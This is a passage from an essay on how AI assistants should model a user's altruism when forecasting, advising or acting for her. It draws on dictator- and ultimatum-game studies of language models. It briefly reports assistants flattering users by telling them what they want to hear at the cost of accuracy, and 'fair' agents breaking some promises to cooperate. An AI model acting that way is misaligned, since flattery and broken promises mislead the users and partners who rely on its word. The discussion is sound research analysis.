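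Research on other subjects gives reasons for caution about relying on what people say they prefer. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their choices and a quarter through their instructions, while the rest did equally well with both. Statements about altruism may be even less reliable, because most people would like to seem generous, while few have a reason to flatter themselves about lotteries.

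The wish to look good can affect minor matters too. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people misjudged which emails they wanted help with, overestimating the importance of urgency and underestimating that of effort. One proposed explanation is that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. Another is that urgent emails are easier to remember. The team leader might likewise remember the year she split the bonus evenly and forget the years she kept most of it.

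Showing her the gift and letting her revise it gives her less room to exaggerate, because real money is at stake. But if the assistant asks "Are you sure?" only after small gifts, she will learn that she is expected to give more, and she will raise some gifts to meet that expectation. The assistant should ask equally often after large gifts.

Her revisions may also reflect whichever argument she heard last. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about which answer to a choice puzzle was rational, and some participants reversed their earlier judgement. A revision is better evidence if she stands by it weeks later and makes similar gifts without a reminder.

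A binding commitment is stronger evidence, but it matters who sees it. If the team leader privately arranges in January to give $400 of a bonus due in June, she probably expects to be tempted and wants to resist. If she announces the plan at a staff meeting, she may be giving to win admiration.

A missing commitment is harder to interpret. Evans and colleagues distinguish "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own temptation, from "naive" ones, who expect to act on their present plans. A sophisticated person takes the detour around the doughnut shop, while a naive one sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. A naive team leader would see no point in committing to $400 because she is sure she will give it anyway, so her refusal to commit would look the same as that of someone content with $306.

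If her statements, revisions and private commitments all point to $400, their agreement strengthens the case for $400 only to the extent that they could be wrong for different reasons. A wish to look generous can inflate all three. Keeping them private from her colleagues may not prevent this, because she may also want to impress the assistant.

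## Does the right model depend on whether the AI predicts, advises or acts?

In an earlier example, the assistant predicted that the team leader would give $300 but transferred $400 when it acted for her, because she had resolved to share more. It would need the $300 figure if she asked it to plan her household budget in a year when she divides the bonus herself, and the $400 figure if she asked it to make the transfer the next year.

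### Two models in one system

On this two-model view, one system should keep a descriptive model of its user for forecasts and a separate model of her endorsed trade-off for choices. A single figure can't do both jobs well. If the assistant used the same gift n for the budget and the transfer, the sum of its squared errors would be

(n − 300)² + (n − 400)²

which is smallest at n = 350. Both answers would then be wrong by $50.

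Some choices need both kinds of model. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. An assistant that makes the proposal for the team leader needs to know which division she would endorse and to predict what the other player will accept. If it idealised him too, as someone who would accept a small share for her sake, it might offer him too little, and he might refuse and leave her with nothing.

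One objection is that the second model may lack evidence, since a record of gifts alone can't show which of the donor's choices were lapses. The second model would then be either a copy of the descriptive model or that model plus the designers' guess. Defenders can accept this and have the assistant ask the donor, or have it use a single estimate until it has evidence for a second.

Edelman and colleagues object to laundered preferences, and they extend the objection to behavioural economists' distinction between "normative" and "behavioral" preferences. It also applies to the two-model view, because someone has to decide that the team leader's regret on a Sunday evening counts and her reluctance on payday does not. The two-model view is easiest to defend when she makes that decision herself.

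It may also be hard to keep the two models separate in one language model. Training that changes what a language model recommends can also change what it predicts, as the comparison of base and aligned models suggests. Developers could test for this by adding a message in which the user says she wishes she gave more. The recommended gift should rise, but the forecast should rise only as much as such wishes usually change behaviour. If both always rise by the same amount, the system is not keeping the two models separate.

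### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles. Their proposal rejects the two-model view's assumption that an assistant should aim at its user's preferences, which they treat only as evidence about people's values.

They suggest some possible standards for an assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants, and is wary of carrying a preference over from one setting to another. It would therefore infer little about the team leader's bonus from her donations to a food bank. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It gives her values priority over a passing request and respects other people. It might try to dissuade her if she wanted to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse if she asked it to harm someone directly.

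An assistant can follow such standards without assuming that users are kinder than they are. Suppose the team leader wants to give her colleague nothing because he annoyed her that morning. The assistant can believe that she means it and still suggest that she wait a day.

However, a standard for good assistance doesn't determine how to split $1,000. If the team leader asks the assistant to divide the money "as I would", the assistant still has to estimate what she would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants must still learn each user's preferences, and say this is separate from learning how to help in light of them. Their proposal therefore doesn't solve the estimation problem, but it gives the assistant rules for when to use an estimate, when to ask and when to refuse.

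Deciding who sets the standard is also difficult. The team leader might prefer assistants that favour their users, while her colleague might prefer ones that favour recipients. When the people affected can't negotiate, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would agree to. The researchers expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's gains. That is plausible for a rule against fraud, but less so for the size of a gift. If designers have to guess what people would agree to, their own views of generosity may still shape the standard.

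AI companies already write down principles for their models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see such methods as a step in the right direction because they make it more explicit that the target is a standard of good assistance. Edelman and colleagues apply their criticism of values written as text to both Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave. They add that developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations.

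### Forecasting what other people will do

A negotiator who expects too much generosity can turn down good offers. Suppose the head of another department has $1,000 to divide, and he lets the team leader choose between $350 now and whatever he decides to give her later. If he is like the average person in the dictator games, she can expect $306 by waiting, so she should take the $350. An assistant that used GPT-4's average forecast of $424 would tell her to wait, at an expected cost of $44. It would make the same mistake with any sure offer between $306 and $424. Even if he would endorse giving more on reflection, she would receive only what he actually gives.

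Telling a model to think like a person may not fix this. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models propose divisions in the ultimatum game, with and without an instruction to decide as a human would. The instruction generally made their offers more generous, although most of the models it affected already offered more than people did. The models were playing the game rather than predicting what people would do, but the result suggests that they associate "human" with "generous" more strongly than human behaviour justifies.

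Optimistic forecasts might still do some good if people give because they expect others to give. Capraro and colleagues warned, conversely, that pessimism could discourage cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a link between expectations and cooperation. In its experiment, 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with other people or with AI agents, then estimated how often other participants had cooperated, earning a bonus for accuracy. Of the beliefs and impressions the researchers measured, this estimate correlated most strongly with how often a participant had cooperated. But participants gave their estimates after playing. Some may have cooperated for other reasons and then assumed that others had done the same, so the correlation does not show that raising expectations would raise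 cooperation.

Even if it would, the effect might not last. Suppose the share of employees who give to an office collection is 15.5% plus half the share they expect to give. If they expect 31%, then 31% give, and the forecast comes true. If the organiser announces 42%, giving rises to

15.5% + ½ · 42% = 36.5%

This is more than before but less than people were told to expect. If they expect 36.5% the next year, about 34% give, and about 32% give the year after. Giving drifts back towards 31%, and the organiser's next forecast may be less convincing.

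The result is different if people's responses are more all-or-nothing. Suppose 31% always give, and another 11% give only if they expect at least 40% to take part. Then a forecast of either 31% or 42% would come true if people believed it, and an accurate descriptive model would include both possibilities. If the organiser chooses to announce 42%, she is influencing the outcome as well as predicting it, and she should be ready to explain that choice to the people who give. She should also find out whether people do respond this way before she spends the extra money.

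### Advising someone who will decide

Advice can differ from usual behaviour without being wrong. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked the older model GPT-3.5 to advise players in the dictator and ultimatum games and collected almost 600,000 valid answers. In the dictator game, it advised giving an average of €6.44 out of €10, about twice what people give when making their own choices. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that people may also recommend more altruism than they practise, so the gap could be smaller if the model's advice were compared with human advice.

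Even so, it is hard to find a standard that would justify giving the other player €6.44. The social norm in Niszczota and Antoniou's study was an equal split, which is also the impartial ideal when money is worth the same to both people. The advice would reflect an idealised version of users' own preferences only if users, on reflection, wanted the other player to have almost two-thirds of the money, and GPT-3.5 had no evidence that they did.

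The advice was also inconsistent. In the ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 suggested offering only €4.13, although people usually offer more when the other player can refuse. The lower figure may come from a misunderstanding of the game, because when the researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the rules, it gave €10 as the amount a proposer keeps after a €2 offer is refused. The correct amount is zero. In another version of the dictator game, where the recipient had previously given the user some money, the advised gift rose with the size of that earlier gift, but small earlier gifts led to less generous advice than none at all, a pattern that no fixed weight on others would produce.

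Generous advice may have little effect on how much people give. Schmidt and colleagues cite research in which people followed advice from both humans and AI mainly when it suited their own interests. If the same holds for the bonus, a team leader who wants to keep most of the money would ignore advice to give $644 but might use advice to give $100 as an excuse.

A flattering assistant could supply that excuse. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, even when that made their answers less accurate. Human raters sometimes preferred the agreeable answer to the correct one, and the preference models that developers train to imitate such ratings sometimes scored it higher too.

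A flattering assistant may recommend giving more or less depending on how the team leader phrases her question. If she says that $100 seems plenty, it may agree, and if she says that she would feel mean giving less than $500, it may agree with that too. Her satisfaction with such advice is poor evidence that she would endorse it a month later.

Models can also favour the user without any hint from her. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose divisions in the ultimatum game, sometimes for themselves and sometimes as advice to a user. Four of the six offered the other player less, on average, when advising. The change was largest for Llama 3.3 70B. In games with another AI over $10, it offered about 92% of the money when playing for itself and about 20% when advising.

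Advice that favours the user can still serve her badly. By Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates, GPT-5 mini advised users who were playing against another person to offer only about 3.5% of $10. In economic theory, a purely self-interested player would accept this, but Polachek and colleagues note that people often refuse offers below 20%. Someone who followed the advice would probably end up with nothing. With an accurate model of the other player, GPT-5 mini would have given a selfish user better advice.

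An AI adviser can present both the descriptive figure and the endorsed one rather than choose between them. It can tell the team leader that she usually gives $300, that she wrote last year that she wanted to give more, and that people in experiments give about 31% to strangers. She can then correct any of this before any money is given.

### Acting on someone's behalf

When an assistant makes the transfer itself, its default behaviour can fill gaps in the user's instructions, and these defaults differ widely between models. Across all of Araujo and Uhlig's conditions, GPT-5 mini offered the other player 7.5% on average, while the small model Llama 3.2 offered 67.9%. If these averages carried over to the $1,000 bonus, the colleague would get $75 from GPT-5 mini and $679 from Llama 3.2, even though the team leader wanted the same thing in both cases.

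Polachek and colleagues found a similar spread among better-known models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They used the instructions from an earlier experiment with villagers in India, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In the ultimatum game, four of the ten models were always more generous than the villagers, two were always less generous, and four were more generous at some stakes and less at others. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing.

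Only five of the ten models offered more when the other player could refuse. The other five offered more when he had no choice, which makes little sense if the goal is to have the offer accepted. Nearly all the models also offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, whereas prior wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers. An AI delegate's gift might therefore depend on whether its instructions mention the user's bank balance.

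Cook and colleagues found that most of the small and medium-sized open models they tested split the money almost evenly in the dictator game. They describe this with a standard formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For gifts of up to half, it can be written as

U = (1 − g) − b·(1 − 2g)

where g is the share given away, 1 − 2g is the giver's lead over the other player, and b measures how much the giver dislikes being ahead. Each extra dollar given costs the giver $1 and shrinks the lead by $2. Giving is therefore worthwhile if 2b is greater than 1. In this simple form, a player with b above ½ gives half and a player with b below ½ gives nothing.

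Cook and colleagues estimate that the models dislike inequality more than people in experiments typically do. A small difference in b can matter a lot, since a delegate with b = 0.6 would give away $500 even if its user had b = 0.4 and would have kept everything. The models also became more self-interested when the researchers described the task as a currency exchange instead of a division of money. An assistant might therefore divide the same bonus differently depending on whether it reads the request as sharing or as accounting.

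Strict standards of fairness don't guarantee generosity either. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (*Fair Like Us?*, 2026) put several models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in the position of one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. The models were more likely than people to accept only divisions in which their own share was worth at least as much to them as anyone else's. They readily accepted swaps that made someone better off and nobody worse off. But unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off.

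A delegate that behaved this way might refuse to give up the trophy for a friend, even if its user would gladly do so. Han and colleagues also trained two open models on the human answers. This mostly made the models give the most common answer more often, without reproducing the variety of people's views. That is a problem for a delegate, whose user may not hold the most common view.

Other people may judge a delegate differently from the person it acts for. In an experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou, participants rated eight of the eleven ways to divide £10 as less appropriate when a language model made the division on a person's behalf than when the person made it. The norm was an equal split in both cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings for the language model were about 0.20 points lower for an equal split and about 0.18 lower for a gift of £3. Ratings did not differ reliably for gifts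 of £8 or more. Part of the penalty seems to be for handing over the decision at all, since even an equal split was rated lower.

An AI delegate that gives more than its user would does not necessarily earn the user goodwill. In Niszczota and Antoniou's first experiment, almost twice as many participants gave their highest rating to handing over all £10 when the giver was a language model as when it was a person. But in the second, they asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game, and participants thought it more acceptable to refuse a language model's offer than a person's. The difference was reliable only for offers of more than half the money. Perhaps participants suspected a mistake or a trick, although the study didn't test this.

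These ratings also don't show what users want, because nobody asked participants how they would want a delegate to spend their own money. A user may choose to give more because she cares what her colleague thinks of a gift given by an AI on her behalf, but the assistant should not assume that she cares.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that very generous agents can invite exploitation. Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing whether to cooperate. Some played with other people and some with AI agents, and the main results come from participants who knew which kind of partner they had. The selfish agents pursued their own payoff, and the "cooperative" agents, which the paper's title calls altruistic, tried to help their human partner. The fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest,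 with slightly more weight on their own.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the altruistic agents, even though these almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Participants who had played with altruistic agents were also divided, with some expecting other people to return the agents' kindness and some expecting them to take advantage of it.

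The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three kinds of agent, and it peaks when an agent breaks a little under a fifth of its promises. This doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the fair agents also differed from the others in other ways. Even if it did help, a user may not want her assistant to lie for her.

These agents played for themselves, so the result doesn't show how to represent a user. But it is evidence that making a delegate more altruistic isn't a safe choice when nobody knows what the user wants. An agent that always gives way may cost its user money and get less cooperation in return than a fair one would. A user who wants to be generous anyway can tell the assistant to be.

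### Choosing for several people

An assistant that serves a whole family or team has to combine its members' preferences, and overestimating altruism can then do a different kind of damage. Suppose option X gives Ann a gain of 6 and Ben nothing, while option Y gives Ann nothing and Ben a gain of 5. Ann counts her own gain in full and adds 0.15 of Ben's, so the 0.15 works like the caring coefficient in Russell's formula. Ben cares only about his own gain. The assistant adds up the value of each option to Ann and Ben, including what Ann adds for Ben's sake.

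| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own gain | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's own gain | 0 | 5 |
| Total if Ann adds 0.15 of Ben's gain | 6 | 5.75 |
| Total if the assistant assumes 0.30 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Total of own gains alone | 6 | 5 |

With the correct figure, X has the higher total, 6 to 5.75. If the assistant overestimates Ann's concern as 0.30, Y has the higher total, 6.5 to 6. Y's total is 5(1 + c), where c is the figure the assistant uses, so any estimate above 0.20 reverses the decision. The mistake harms Ann, who values X at 6 and Y at only 0.75. She would prefer X even if she cared about Ben twice as much.

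The table also shows why some people object to this method even when the estimate is right. Ben's gain of 5 counts once because it is good for Ben, and then part of it counts again because Ann cares about him. This is double counting. It favours people whom others care about. If ten friends each added 0.15 of Ben's gain, his 5 would count as

5 · (1 + 10 · 0.15) = 12.5

A lonely person would need a gain of 12.5 to get the same consideration, so someone could lose out to Ben just because they have few friends.

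A defender of the method can reply that Ann's concern for Ben is a real preference, and that ignoring it fails to respect her. Whether including it counts Ben's benefit twice depends on Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. If Ann feels sympathy, Ben's good fortune makes her happier, and that happiness is a separate benefit to her. If she acts from commitment, supporting him only on principle, his gain may matter to her without making her better off, and counting it as a benefit to her counts it twice.

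Even for sympathy, the assistant needs to know how much happier Ann will actually be. She may wish she took more pleasure in Ben's success, but wishing doesn't make her feel it. An endorsed weight of 0.30 would be a good reason for an assistant that acts for Ann alone to be more generous to Ben, but using that weight in a total of everyone's benefits would count happiness that Ann doesn't feel.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a way to avoid most of the problem. They distinguish people's "welfare preferences", which concern only their own welfare, from their all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. They argue that Harsanyi's case for adding up people's preferences fits welfare preferences best. An assistant that followed this advice would ask Ann how much each option benefits her, rather than which she thinks is best overall. Adding up the answers would then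 give 6 for X and 5 for Y. The calculation would not use an estimate of her altruism, so overestimating it could do no harm.

Y could still win. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss giving priority to people who are worse off when combining preferences. If Ben is much poorer than Ann, the family might decide to multiply his gains by 1.3. Y would then win 6.5 to 6, the same totals as with the mistaken estimate of Ann's concern. But the family would have chosen the rule openly, and Ann could argue that 1.3 is too high.
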